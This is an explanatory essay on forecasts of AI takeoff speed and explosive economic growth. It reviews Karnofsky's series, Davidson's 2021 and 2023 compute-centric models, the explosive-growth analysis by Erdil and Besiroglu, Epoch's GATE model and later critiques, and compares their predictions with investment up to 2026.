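Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* (October 2021) identified what he considered the weakest part of the series. He was confident that AI able to do everything involved in scientific progress would have the effects he described. But AI might do only 99% of it. For example, it might propose experiments without being able to run them, or need a regulator's permission to run them. The last 1% could then slow everything down. Even AI that could do every task might have to wait for the results of physical experiments.

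This problem also affects the evidence on timing. Karnofsky had cited a survey that asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. He worried that some respondents had imagined slightly less capable AI, or AI that people would not trust with important work. Such systems might arrive on the predicted date but have far less effect.

He accepted all of this, but replied that only a few activities might need extreme automation. AI could be enough if it developed better computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and probes that could build more computers in space. Together these would produce ever more energy, materials and computing power, even if people still did most other jobs.

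Davidson's requirement, much faster automation across a very wide range of tasks, was broader but less strict. In the task-based model by Aghion and colleagues, leaving 1% of tasks unautomated need not prevent explosive growth. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half, an economy that has automated 99% of its tasks can produce up to 2,500 times as much as one that has automated half of them. At 30% annual growth, reaching that limit would take about 30 years. However, the model assumes that displaced workers can all move to the remaining tasks. Extra workers could speed up laboratory work that can be shared among more people, but not a clinical trial that takes five years however many people work on it. The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is therefore most serious where progress depends on processes that extra workers can't speed up.

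Karnofsky admitted that he had not shown how AI could avoid such delays. He expected further study to support his view, partly because he had talked with people on different sides and judged how well informed they were. He acknowledged that this basis was less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could automate.

### Would automating research be enough?

PASTA automates research, so the series' argument depends heavily on whether automating research alone would cause explosive growth. In a footnote to the Cold Takes note, Karnofsky wrote that most growth models predict explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. He thought automating research alone would be enough, and referred readers to Davidson's discussion.

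Davidson was more cautious on this point. He too expected an explosion, but he agreed that AI might fully automate research without causing one if people still produced the goods. He added that growth would at least rise temporarily while AI was taking over research, and that ideas might not always get harder to find so quickly. In an appendix, he wrote that making machines good substitutes for people in only research or only production "may not be sufficient".

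In his footnote, Karnofsky shares Davidson's expectation but leaves out the conditions. He went further in his summary of the series, writing that, according to standard growth models, any technology that could fully automate innovation would send productivity to infinity this century. The models in Davidson's report imply this only if machines also take over production, or if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. Whether it would happen this century also depends on when the technology arrives, which the growth models cannot predict.

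Karnofsky's list of computers, solar panels, robots and space probes is closer to what the models require, because it includes mining and manufacturing. In that part of the economy, AI would do both the research and the production.

In a later guide to his writing on AI, Karnofsky said the most central point of the series was that the right kind of AI could cause "explosive acceleration in the rate of progress". He concluded that people could not safely put off the stranger risks of AI until they had dealt with the more immediate ones. This version of the argument depends less on gross world product, because rapid scientific progress could produce new weapons or uncontrollable AI even if shortages elsewhere held back the production of ordinary goods. The argument still requires research to become much faster, so the delays from experiments remain a problem.

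## How did the 2023 compute-centric framework turn the loop into a takeoff forecast?

Davidson's 2021 report described how growth could speed up once AI can do people's work, but it did not estimate how long AI would take to go from being useful to being able to replace people. In 2023 he built a model to forecast this. He released a draft report in January, and Open Philanthropy published the report in June. Davidson measured "takeoff speed" as the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His median forecast was about three years.

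The new question came partly from growth economics. Growth models tend to predict a large acceleration if machines take over both production and research. How sudden it is depends on how quickly AI goes from doing few tasks to doing nearly all of them, and on how long it then takes to build enough computers for AI to far outproduce the people it replaces. Davidson estimated both by tying automation to the computing power used to train AI. In the full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, he credited the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas.

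### From growth rates to tasks

Davidson distinguished "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" and mainly forecast the first, because regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of equipment could hold growth down while AI became extremely capable. Continuing to measure AI by its effect on growth, for example by forecasting the time from 5% to 20% annual growth, would have made the forecast easier to check. Reviewers of the 2021 report had raised most of these delays as objections to explosive growth, and measuring capabilities sets the delays aside without answering the objections.

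A cognitive task is anything that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it, but not the physical work. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if enough computing power exists to replace everyone who does it, and if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, whether or not they have made them.

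The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary, but Davidson thought AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and might already be transforming the world at 50%. Workers received about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output, so automating 20% of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. In 2023, he put AI's economic impact below $100 billion a year, which suggested that it could not yet readily automate even 1% of tasks.

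He had practical reasons to care about the length of this period. A short takeoff would leave less time to notice warning signs and to do safety research on systems that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. It would also make a single developer more likely to gain a decisive lead.

### Effective compute

The Full Takeoff Model, as Davidson called it, starts from the size of the largest AI training run:

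effective compute = S × H × D

Here D is the money spent on computing for the run, H is the number of computations a dollar buys, and S is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020. If better algorithms let developers train the same system with half as many computations, S doubles. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of the three factors. In Davidson's example, spending grows at a continuously compounded rate of 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each, so effective compute grows at a rate of 110% and becomes a million times larger in about 13 years.

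This part of the model comes from Cotra's biological anchors. Her median estimate was that training transformative AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^35 computations. Davidson raised this to 10^36 for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks, which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The largest training run by mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 computations.

To forecast takeoff, he also needed a figure for AI that can do 20% of tasks. His best guess was 10^32, a ten-thousandth of the AGI requirement, and he considered any ratio from about 10 to 100 million plausible. He called this ratio the "effective FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The evidence for its size was weak and pointed in different directions:

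| Evidence | Size of gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| The language model GPT-3 took 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and takeoff might need two more improvements that large | About 100,000 |
| Language models seemed likely to master some tests with far less computing than others | 10,000 or more |
| Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points | About 100 |
| Learning month-long tasks may take far more computing than learning ten-second ones | More than 100,000 |
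| Automating part of a job is often nearly as hard as automating all of it | Smaller than otherwise |

Davidson said the brain-size estimate involved extrapolating "heroically". A brain ten times larger would correspond to about 120 extra IQ points, which he thought would be enough to go from doing 20% of tasks to all of them. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times as much computing to train.

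### How fast could people close the gap?

Davidson first calculated how quickly effective compute would grow if AI never helped with the work. He assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending would then grow faster. These were his assumptions for the period after that:

| Input | Growth |
|---|---|
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles every 3 years |
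| Share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run | Roughly triples each year, up to a limit |
| Computations per dollar | Double about every 3 years at first, then faster |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles about every 2.2 years |

The bottom two rows come from semi-endogenous growth theory. Under the ideas equation from the earlier models, technology is proportional to the total research done so far raised to the power 1/(1−φ). Davidson's data implied that each doubling of total spending on hardware research doubles computations per dollar five times. The exponent is therefore 5, which gives a φ of 0.8, the value for hardware in his 2021 report.

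For software, each doubling of total research spending gives only 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so φ is 0.2, much lower than the 0.85 he had listed for machine-learning software in 2021. Most measurements suggested that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but he deliberately assumed a slower 2.5 years for the algorithms relevant to AGI.

With these inputs, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while developers are putting a rising share of the world's chips into the largest training run, and about 2.5-fold a year once that share reaches its limit. Raising the share provides a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 1,000 depends on slower growth in spending, hardware and software, so closing the whole gap takes about eight years.

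### What happens when AI helps?

The loop begins when AI can do some of the tasks in production and research. The model has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. According to its mathematical guide, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it combines Cotra's framework with earlier economic models of automation, such as Aghion and colleagues' task model.

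Suppose AI automates a fraction x of the tasks, and people immediately move to the rest. If AI only matches what people used to produce on each task, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−x), because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. If AI can do unlimited amounts of the automated work, the remaining tasks limit output. In a simplified version of the model without equipment, Davidson's best guess was that output could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1−x)³.

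| Tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, which Davidson had also used in his exchange with Benjamin Jones. The same formula applies to research if "output" means the research done in a year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft, Davidson estimated that by the start of takeoff, AI research would be going about 1.3 times as fast if AI had automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast if AI had automated 40%.

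The full model also includes tasks that only equipment can do. If AI did unlimited amounts of every cognitive task but nobody built more equipment, GDP would rise about sixfold and hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. Davidson called his guess about these bottlenecks "wild". In software research, the equipment is the computing power used for experiments.

At each time step, the model:

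1. calculates effective compute in the largest training run;
2. works out which tasks AI can now do, and whether enough chips exist to run it;
3. calculates how much this raises output and research;
4. uses the new output and research to update spending, hardware and software for the next step.

This loop is narrower than the one in the 2021 report, in which AI workers produced new ideas of every kind. In the 2023 model, AI improves only chips and algorithms, while technology in the rest of the economy follows a path that Davidson set in advance. Faster progress in medicine or energy, for example, would therefore raise growth above what the model predicts.

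In simulations, help from AI made takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. Davidson found almost the same result with a much simpler model, in which progress is 1/r times as fast as it would be without AI when a fraction r of the tasks remains. Progress is therefore 1.25 times as fast when 80% of tasks remain, and ten times as fast when 10% remain. Doing the last 80% of tasks takes 0.8 units of time at constant speed but 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units if progress accelerates in this way, which is 2.5 times as fast.

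### The forecast

Davidson reached his three-year median in several steps:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, with no help from AI | About 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automating research and production | About 5 years |
| Median when the gap and other inputs vary | About 4 years |
| Median when AI research may also be easier to automate than other work | About 3 years |

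The second estimate is longer than the first because the full model includes more bottlenecks. AI then removes about seven of the 12 years, mostly by speeding up research, but also by raising output, which increases the money available for computing.

The report's abstract gives a gap of 10,000 and a median takeoff of three years, but these figures come from different calculations, so they can't be combined to conclude that effective compute grows more than twentyfold a year. With a gap of 10,000, takeoff lasts about five years, so effective compute grows about sixfold a year. The three-year figure is the median of 10,000 simulations in which the median gap is about 2,000, which implies growth of about thirteenfold a year. The gap is smaller in the simulations because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs under which AI would already have automated more of the economy than it had.

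In the simulations, takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in 10% of cases and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. Davidson's own range was wider, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. These figures apply only if AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100.

Increased spending matters most in the fastest takeoffs. If the gap is only a factor of 100, developers can cover a factor of 10 by using a larger share of existing chips. Takeoff then lasts two to three years, even without help from AI. Most takeoffs of under a year combined a small gap with plenty of chips to redirect, and in many of them AI was already doing much of the research.

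The framework's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. When Davidson used Cotra's method with the same estimates of the computing needed, the median was 2053. He attributed about six years of a typical difference between the two methods to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending.

The simulations also forecast explosive growth, the subject of the 2021 report, and it typically begins before full automation. Two years before AI could automate all cognitive work, the median doubling time of gross world product was 2.4 years, equivalent to growth of about 33% a year. One year before, it was 0.7 years. Davidson thought these growth rates were too high because the model lets firms put AI to work immediately. If people kept control of AI, he expected it to take about ten years to go from actually using AI for 20% of economic tasks to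 using it for more than 95%, because habit, caution and opposition from workers and firms would slow its adoption.

### Which inputs matter most?

The amount of computing needed for AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 computations, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. If AGI needs less computing, there is less room for a large gap, and developers would reach the start of takeoff while they still had many chips to redirect.

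The size of the gap came second, followed by the "parallelisation penalty", the exponent λ for duplicated work in the ideas equation. At Davidson's best guess of 0.7, doubling research effort speeds up progress by 62%. The returns to software research also mattered a lot, as did how much easier AI research is to automate than other work.

For a given AGI requirement, a larger gap slows takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. In Davidson's simulations, shortening takeoff by two years typically delayed AGI by three years.

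A critic who examined the model's code doubted that Davidson's result applied to AI in general, because stronger bottlenecks could slow takeoff and also reduce the help early systems give to research. When the critic increased the gap to ten million, strengthened the bottlenecks in research and removed the option of letting AI think for longer, the model gave a slower takeoff and a later AGI. Davidson's result therefore holds only if whatever slows takeoff does not also delay AGI in some other way.

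The critic also found that, oddly, the model's assumptions make the easiest tasks easier to automate when the only change is to make the hardest tasks harder. The model spaces the computing requirements for each level of automation in fixed proportion to the gap between the requirements for 20% of tasks and for AGI. Raising the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 while leaving the 20% requirement alone therefore lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks more than tenfold, and investment starts to surge about two and a half years earlier.

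### Does more computing mean more capable AI?

The framework assumes that some amount of computing would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. This makes AI progress easy to calculate, but the framework can't easily account for a method that lets AI do something new.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of the draft, criticises this assumption. The reviewer thought a trick like chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to reason in steps, might push AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years, and that measures of how efficiently algorithms use computing would not capture it. Better algorithms can also help more as training runs grow. In one comparison of two types of language model, the newer type's advantage increased with the amount of computing. If that pattern continued from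 10^24 to 10^36 computations, the takeoff model would underestimate the gain by a factor of about 150.

Other criticisms from the same reviewer point towards a slower takeoff. The reviewer argues that the gap should measure the difference between the easiest and hardest economically useful tasks for AI. Comparing people with different brain sizes gives only a minimum for the gap, because AI may find some human tasks much harder than others. If one argument gives a minimum of 100 and another a minimum of 10,000, the gap must be at least 10,000, so averaging the two makes no sense.

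Davidson agreed that much of the evidence for a small gap ignored AI's uneven abilities. He noted that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without getting close to automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of today's tasks using methods that don't help automate the rest. He also gave a 6% chance that a sudden breakthrough near the human level would be worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and he raised his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year to allow for such jumps.

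Training data are missing from the equation too. In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Trent Kannegieter argued that low-quality text written by AI could contaminate the internet and that copyright lawsuits could restrict what developers may use. Davidson listed data among the model's limitations and said that including data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers could get more. Kannegieter also doubted that more computing alone would give language models abstract reasoning. They have since become far better at it, but much of the improvement came from training them to reason at length, which supports his doubt.

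The framework focused on training, but it already partly accounted for thinking time. An AI system that produces many answers and selects the best can sometimes match a much larger one. Davidson found that allowing for this brought full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario. The reviewer thought the effect was likely enough that the main results should include it.

### Will the remaining tasks hold everything up?

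One commenter asked whether the model allowed for Baumol's cost disease. Davidson answered that the task model already includes it, because the tasks that AI can't do increasingly limit production. Takeoff is therefore slower than with a Cobb–Douglas function, which has weaker bottlenecks.

The strength of the bottlenecks is still a judgement. Davidson made them weaker in research than in the wider economy because of a thought experiment, in which he imagined copying the smartest minds into computers and running billions of them at 100 times human speed. He thought they could speed up research enormously but, with existing technology, could not increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much. Benjamin Jones had argued that experiments limit research too. If that is true of AI research, the thought experiment overstates how much the extra minds would achieve.

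The model also assumes that people who lose work to AI move immediately to the remaining tasks. Davidson accepted that this was wrong when AI takes over an entire job, such as truck driving. He expected the error to matter less in AI research, where AI would more often take over parts of a job and leave the researcher to do the rest.

Automation may also create new tasks that AI can't do. Davidson suggested accounting for them by raising the AGI requirement and strengthening the bottlenecks. The critic who examined the code replied that the number of new tasks depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. A user would then have to guess the length of takeoff before running the model that is meant to forecast it.

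### Can past research predict future progress?

The same commenter thought semi-endogenous growth models had too little evidence behind them to support a forecast. Davidson replied that he knew of no better way to predict how research spending turns into progress. If research effort keeps growing at its recent rate, the models predict about the same progress as extending past trends. If effort grows faster, as it would if investment jumped or AI did much of the work, extending the trend would underestimate progress. To allow for large errors, he varied the returns to research widely in the simulations.

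This reply makes a good case for using the models to compare different levels of research effort, but it is weaker support for the particular numbers, because AI could raise effort far beyond anything in the data. Kannegieter argued that λ should be much lower than 0.7, because companies and countries racing to build AI duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.1, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 7%, and the forecast for full automation moves from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess version he used. Another forecaster objected that AI might make each researcher faster instead of adding more of them. If it halves the time every project takes, duplication doesn't increase.

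The reviewer of the draft also asked for tests against history, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its predictions with what happened over the next ten years. Even this test would be imperfect, since Davidson had chosen some of the inputs to fit those years. The reviewer compared the whole exercise to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

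### Who pays for the computing?

Closing the gap requires enormous investment, but the model leaves out investors' decisions about whether it will be profitable. In the model, spending grows faster after wake-up, at rates Davidson based partly on the growth of munitions production in wartime and of defence and space research after the Second World War. He called the missing profit motive "a significant weakness of the report". He wrote that AI companies might not capture enough of the value they create to raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, which would make takeoff slower.

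Epoch, the research organisation that had programmed Davidson's model, later built *GATE* (2025). In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt judged *GATE* better at modelling how AI earns money that pays for more chip factories.

### The forecast and events up to 2026

Davidson was too cautious about how early investors would spend heavily on AI. In his best-guess scenario, they wake up once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year, which happens in about 2034. By 2026, AI companies' revenue was still a small fraction of $3 trillion, but the largest technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely for AI, because of what they expected it to do.

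AI has also begun to do a substantial part of AI research, and measurements in 2026 suggest that this is speeding up progress. Davidson had expected AI to transform its own field before the wider economy. But he also wrote in 2023 that AGI by 2030 was unlikely, and his central estimate was that AGI would need 10^36 computations. The early rise in investment and AI's growing role in research both make his 2043 median look late. They fit better with the version that uses 10^31 computations, in which full automation arrives in about 2034 and takeoff lasts less than two years.

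The three-year forecast is still hard to test. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, whether or not firms use it that way, and Davidson acknowledged that this share would be hard to measure. Revenue is a poor guide because it depends on how far firms have adopted AI. Without an agreed starting date, an observer in 2026 could not say whether takeoff had begun.

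## How did later models of the whole economy change the picture?

Davidson's 2023 framework assumed a rate of growth in spending and mostly left out the obstacles that could keep capable AI from enlarging the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI, which had programmed the model, worked on both problems. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much growth would still be possible given each obstacle. Two years later, Epoch released *GATE*, a model of the world economy in which investment in AI depends on its returns.

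Both projects have close ties to Davidson's work. Ege Erdil had reviewed the 2021 report, and he and Tamay Besiroglu thanked Davidson for feedback and Open Philanthropy for its support. They also adopted his threshold of 30% annual growth, but required only a single year in which GWP exceeds its previous peak by that much. Davidson's probabilities required more than ten years of such growth.

### Three arguments for explosive growth

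One argument restates the ideas feedback loop. Output is Y = A·K^β, where K includes AI workers as well as other equipment, and a fixed share of output pays for research. In the notation of the earlier models, growth accelerates if

β + λ/(1−φ) > 1

Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the United States makes the second term about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Davidson's threshold for partial automation was higher, at about three quarters, because in his version research also needed inputs that the economy could not accumulate. Full automation should make β equal to 1, so growth would accelerate even if production had sharply diminishing returns.

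Another argument needs no new ideas at all. Suppose technology stands still, an AI worker is as productive as the average American worker, and people invest a fraction s of output in AI workers and other capital. If an AI worker costs c dollars to build and nothing wears out, output eventually grows at a rate of about

1,262·s / c^0.7

The constant comes from American output, employment and capital in 2019. To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu combined the price of AI chips with Carlsmith's best guess that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computations a second. This gives $15,000 per worker, but the result changes a lot under other assumptions:

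| Assumption | Cost of an AI worker | Share of output people must invest for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Brain does 10^15 computations a second | $15,000 | 20% |
| Same, but 30% of AI workers and capital wears out each year | $15,000 | 40% |
| Same as the top row, plus a $100,000 robot for each worker | $115,000 | 83% |
| Brain does 10^16 computations a second | $150,000 | 100% |

The world saves about 27% of its output, so at 2023 chip prices only the most favourable assumption gives explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu mention the price of industrial robots but leave it out of their formula, and many AI workers would not need a robot. If the cost-effectiveness of chips keeps doubling every 2.5 years, then after ten years explosive growth would require investing only about 14% of output, even under the higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

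AI might also cause a large one-time increase in output without permanently raising growth. If people still have to do 10% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution is one half, unlimited AI work on the other 90% multiplies output by 100. At 30% growth a year, that increase takes about 18 years, so a faster transition must include at least one year of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu trusted this argument least, partly because the supply of AI work would be limited. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion.

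### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu then rated how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all human work. They used "unlikely" for a 10–33% chance and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

| Objection | Their main reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains from using it are too large | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Output could grow about 100-fold first | Unlikely |
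| Automation takes decades | Most of the gains come near the end | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to use without supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past GDP estimates show no consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research becomes much harder | AI workers can multiply without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human work | Even a strong preference allows a large rise in output | Very unlikely |
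| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The limits are too far away | Very unlikely |

Regulation has become easier to imagine because training AI takes large data centres that governments can find. Erdil and Besiroglu thought restrictions on training runs above about 10^27 computations could work for some time. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They expected controls to resemble those on nuclear weapons, which have slowed proliferation without stopping it.

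Their historical example is England, which tried to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence on whether governments could restrict its use at home.

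Erdil and Besiroglu first used history to judge the risk from scarce inputs. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since farming began, with one major bottleneck, when population stopped growing in step with output. A simple statistical rule applied to this record gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth rates rise another tenfold. One event is very little evidence, and they lowered the figure after looking at particular inputs. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if each dollar of output needed as much land as it does today, output could grow 67-fold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30%. Sunlight could supply about 1,000 times as much energy as people now use.

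Capital is a more immediate problem, because economies have never built it up as fast as explosive growth requires. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, which is only half that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI could help make up the difference.

If automation were slow, growth might never reach 30% a year, however large the total gain. A 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years is only 12% a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu thought 30–40 years was the longest plausible time between AI's first noticeable effects on the economy and full automation. They also expected most of the gains to come at the end, because the last unautomated tasks limit total output. With an elasticity of two thirds, going from 50% to 51% of tasks automated raises the limit on output by 6%, going from 90% to 91% raises it by 37%, and going from 98% to 99% multiplies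 it by eight. This reply works only if automation gets close to 100%.

People may always want humans to do some tasks, just as they still watch human chess players although computers play better. In Erdil and Besiroglu's most pessimistic case, people insist on human work for a quarter of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third. AI could still raise output eightfold, which would take about eight years at 30% growth. That would be explosive growth by their definition but not by Davidson's. They thought 5–10% of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7 were more realistic, and with those values output could rise 2,000- to 20,000-fold.

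Physical limits allow even more. By one estimate, computers on Earth could do 10^40 computations a year, enough to run about ten million times as many virtual workers as there are people. If each worker used as much energy as a person does today, energy would limit their number sooner, but only after the workforce had grown to 1,000 to 10,000 times its current size.

If the nine ratings were independent, the chance that none of the objections prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate was somewhat higher. They considered explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AI can do most or all tasks, and called estimates below 20% unreasonably low. They expected the objections to be right or wrong together. If huge numbers of AI workers are good at solving problems, they will find ways around most bottlenecks, and if they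 are not, several bottlenecks will probably hold growth back at once.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at 30% overall and 60% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu described the 30% as his estimate if such AI arrives, but the 60% is the figure comparable to their own 33–66%. The two analyses therefore broadly agree about what AI would do to growth, and disagree more about whether suitable AI will arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of seeing both widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. Combined with their 33–66%, this implies at least a 75% chance that the AI arrives, whereas Davidson gave 45% by 2080. They left the case for its arrival to other work, including Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts.

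### Letting returns determine investment

Erdil and Besiroglu mostly considered the obstacles one at a time. *GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, combines several of them in a year-by-year simulation. Investment in chips, hardware research and software research increases effective compute. This lets AI do more tasks and adds AI workers to do them. The extra output then pays for consumption and further investment.

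By default, AI can do every task once effective compute in training reaches 10^36.5 computations, a figure based on Cotra's estimates. AI can do about 10% of tasks at the start, and this share begins to rise at around 10^30.5 computations. From there, each tenfold increase automates about another 15%. Going from 20% to 100% therefore takes more than five tenfold increases, compared with four in Davidson's best guess. Developers can also let AI think for longer, which has at most the same effect as making the training run about 300 times larger.

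Once AI can do a task, the model calculates how many workers the available computing power can replace. For the hardest tasks, each AI worker needs 10^24 computations a year, or about $1 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. The easiest tasks need a billionth as much. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so bottlenecks are slightly stronger than in Davidson's framework.

In GATE, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and hardware and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. A computer program searches for the plan that maximizes a typical household's well-being over 160 years.

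The planner discounts future consumption by 5% a year and gives extra consumption less weight as people become richer. At the default setting, doubling people's consumption reduces the value of a further dollar by about 63%. The planner keeps investing in chips until another dollar spent on them adds no more to well-being than a dollar consumed today. Investment therefore depends on its returns, but the model has no companies, profits or prices. It calculates what would be best for the household, which may differ from what competing companies would do.

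The planner cannot buy all the chips at once, because faster expansion makes them more expensive. If new chips each year equal a fraction x of the existing stock, their average cost compared with the normal price is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

| New chips per year, as a share of the existing stock | Average cost compared with the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% (enough to replace worn-out chips) | 2.3 times |
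| 50% | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

In Epoch AI's model, adding new buildings and machines equal to the whole existing stock costs only 1.5 times the normal price. The model makes the supply of chips much harder to expand, because a chip factory takes about two years to build and depends on highly specialised equipment. Exactly how steeply the cost rises is a judgement.

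### A default run

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, described what happens with the default settings:

| Stage of the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI investment of $25 trillion, 24% of GWP |
| 2027 | GWP grows by 23% |
| AI can do 30% of tasks | Growth may exceed 20% |
| AI can do 50–70% of tasks | Growth passes 30% |

They had expected explosive growth but were surprised by how early it came. They did not believe the figure for 2027 and called it "far too aggressive to be plausible". They therefore tested three changes that should slow growth:

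- The planner sees only a tenth of the effect of research spending, because real developers cannot capture all the benefits.
- The planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks.
- People who lose work to AI never move to other tasks.

With all three changes, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive near full automation. In this run too, AI eventually becomes able to do every task, even though the planner doubts it will. The test therefore shows that explosive growth can happen despite these particular delays and bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that full automation is possible.

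In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Benzell and Fradkin tried other settings. One of the most important is the range of computing over which automation happens. By default, it covers the last 55% of the distance, measured in factors of ten, between today's largest training run and the requirement for full automation. When they reduced this to 40%, AI needed about 40 times as much effective compute before it could start taking over more tasks, which delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028 and also delayed full automation.

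Even with the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed, growth reached 10% in 2030. Benzell and Fradkin considered this a flaw, because a model for exploring different futures should be able to produce one without a takeoff.

The biggest omission in *GATE* is the general loop between output and ideas that was central to the 2021 report, and including it would make growth faster. Only chips and algorithms improve in the model, while all other technology stays constant. Epoch left the loop out partly because it can imply unlimited future consumption, which makes it difficult to calculate the best plan. Explosive growth in GATE comes from the rapid multiplication of AI workers, which Erdil and Besiroglu had argued could be enough without new ideas.

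Other simplifications make growth too easy. In the model, AI can do physical tasks without robots, training data never run out, and land has no effect on output at the default settings. Epoch also warned that the model probably predicts poorly after full automation, when AI training stops because no human tasks are left to learn.

### Predicted and actual investment

The prediction for 2025 was far too high. The model's default run put AI spending that year at about $25 trillion, 125 times the roughly $200 billion that Epoch estimated major AI firms had spent in 2024. Actual spending in 2025 and 2026 was in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, less than 4% of the model's figure for 2025.

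When Epoch announced *GATE* in March 2025, it already described the model's immediate jump in AI investment, then nearly $20 trillion a year, as unrealistic.

The optimal investment is so large because full automation would be so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much annually, bringing it forward from 2036 to 2035 would be worth about $31 trillion in 2025, at a discount rate of 5%. This rough calculation ignores the fact that extra consumption is worth less to people who are already richer.

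Potlogea and Ho could not explain why actual investment was so much lower than in the model. Allowing for the benefits that developers cannot capture hardly changed the result. Adding uncertainty about how many tasks AI can do reduced the model's 2025 investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%, still far above the actual level. They suggested that investors might also fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or see mistakes in the model that its builders had missed.

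Potlogea and Ho still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But the gap is at least as good evidence that the model overestimates the returns. Investors have a strong incentive to find profitable opportunities, and the model was wrong about investment, the part of the economy it was meant to explain better than Davidson's framework did.

Benzell and Fradkin pointed to several possible causes. Competing laboratories train the same kind of AI five times, which a single planner would not do. People who expect to be much richer might also save less than they do in the model, leaving less money for chips. The model also uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as hard to substitute for each other as two steps in the same job.

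They put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, because output would have to rise that much on average across the whole world economy, including housing, mining and cleaning. The forecast of such fast growth also depended on investment that did not happen, so by the end of 2026 there was little reason to expect it.

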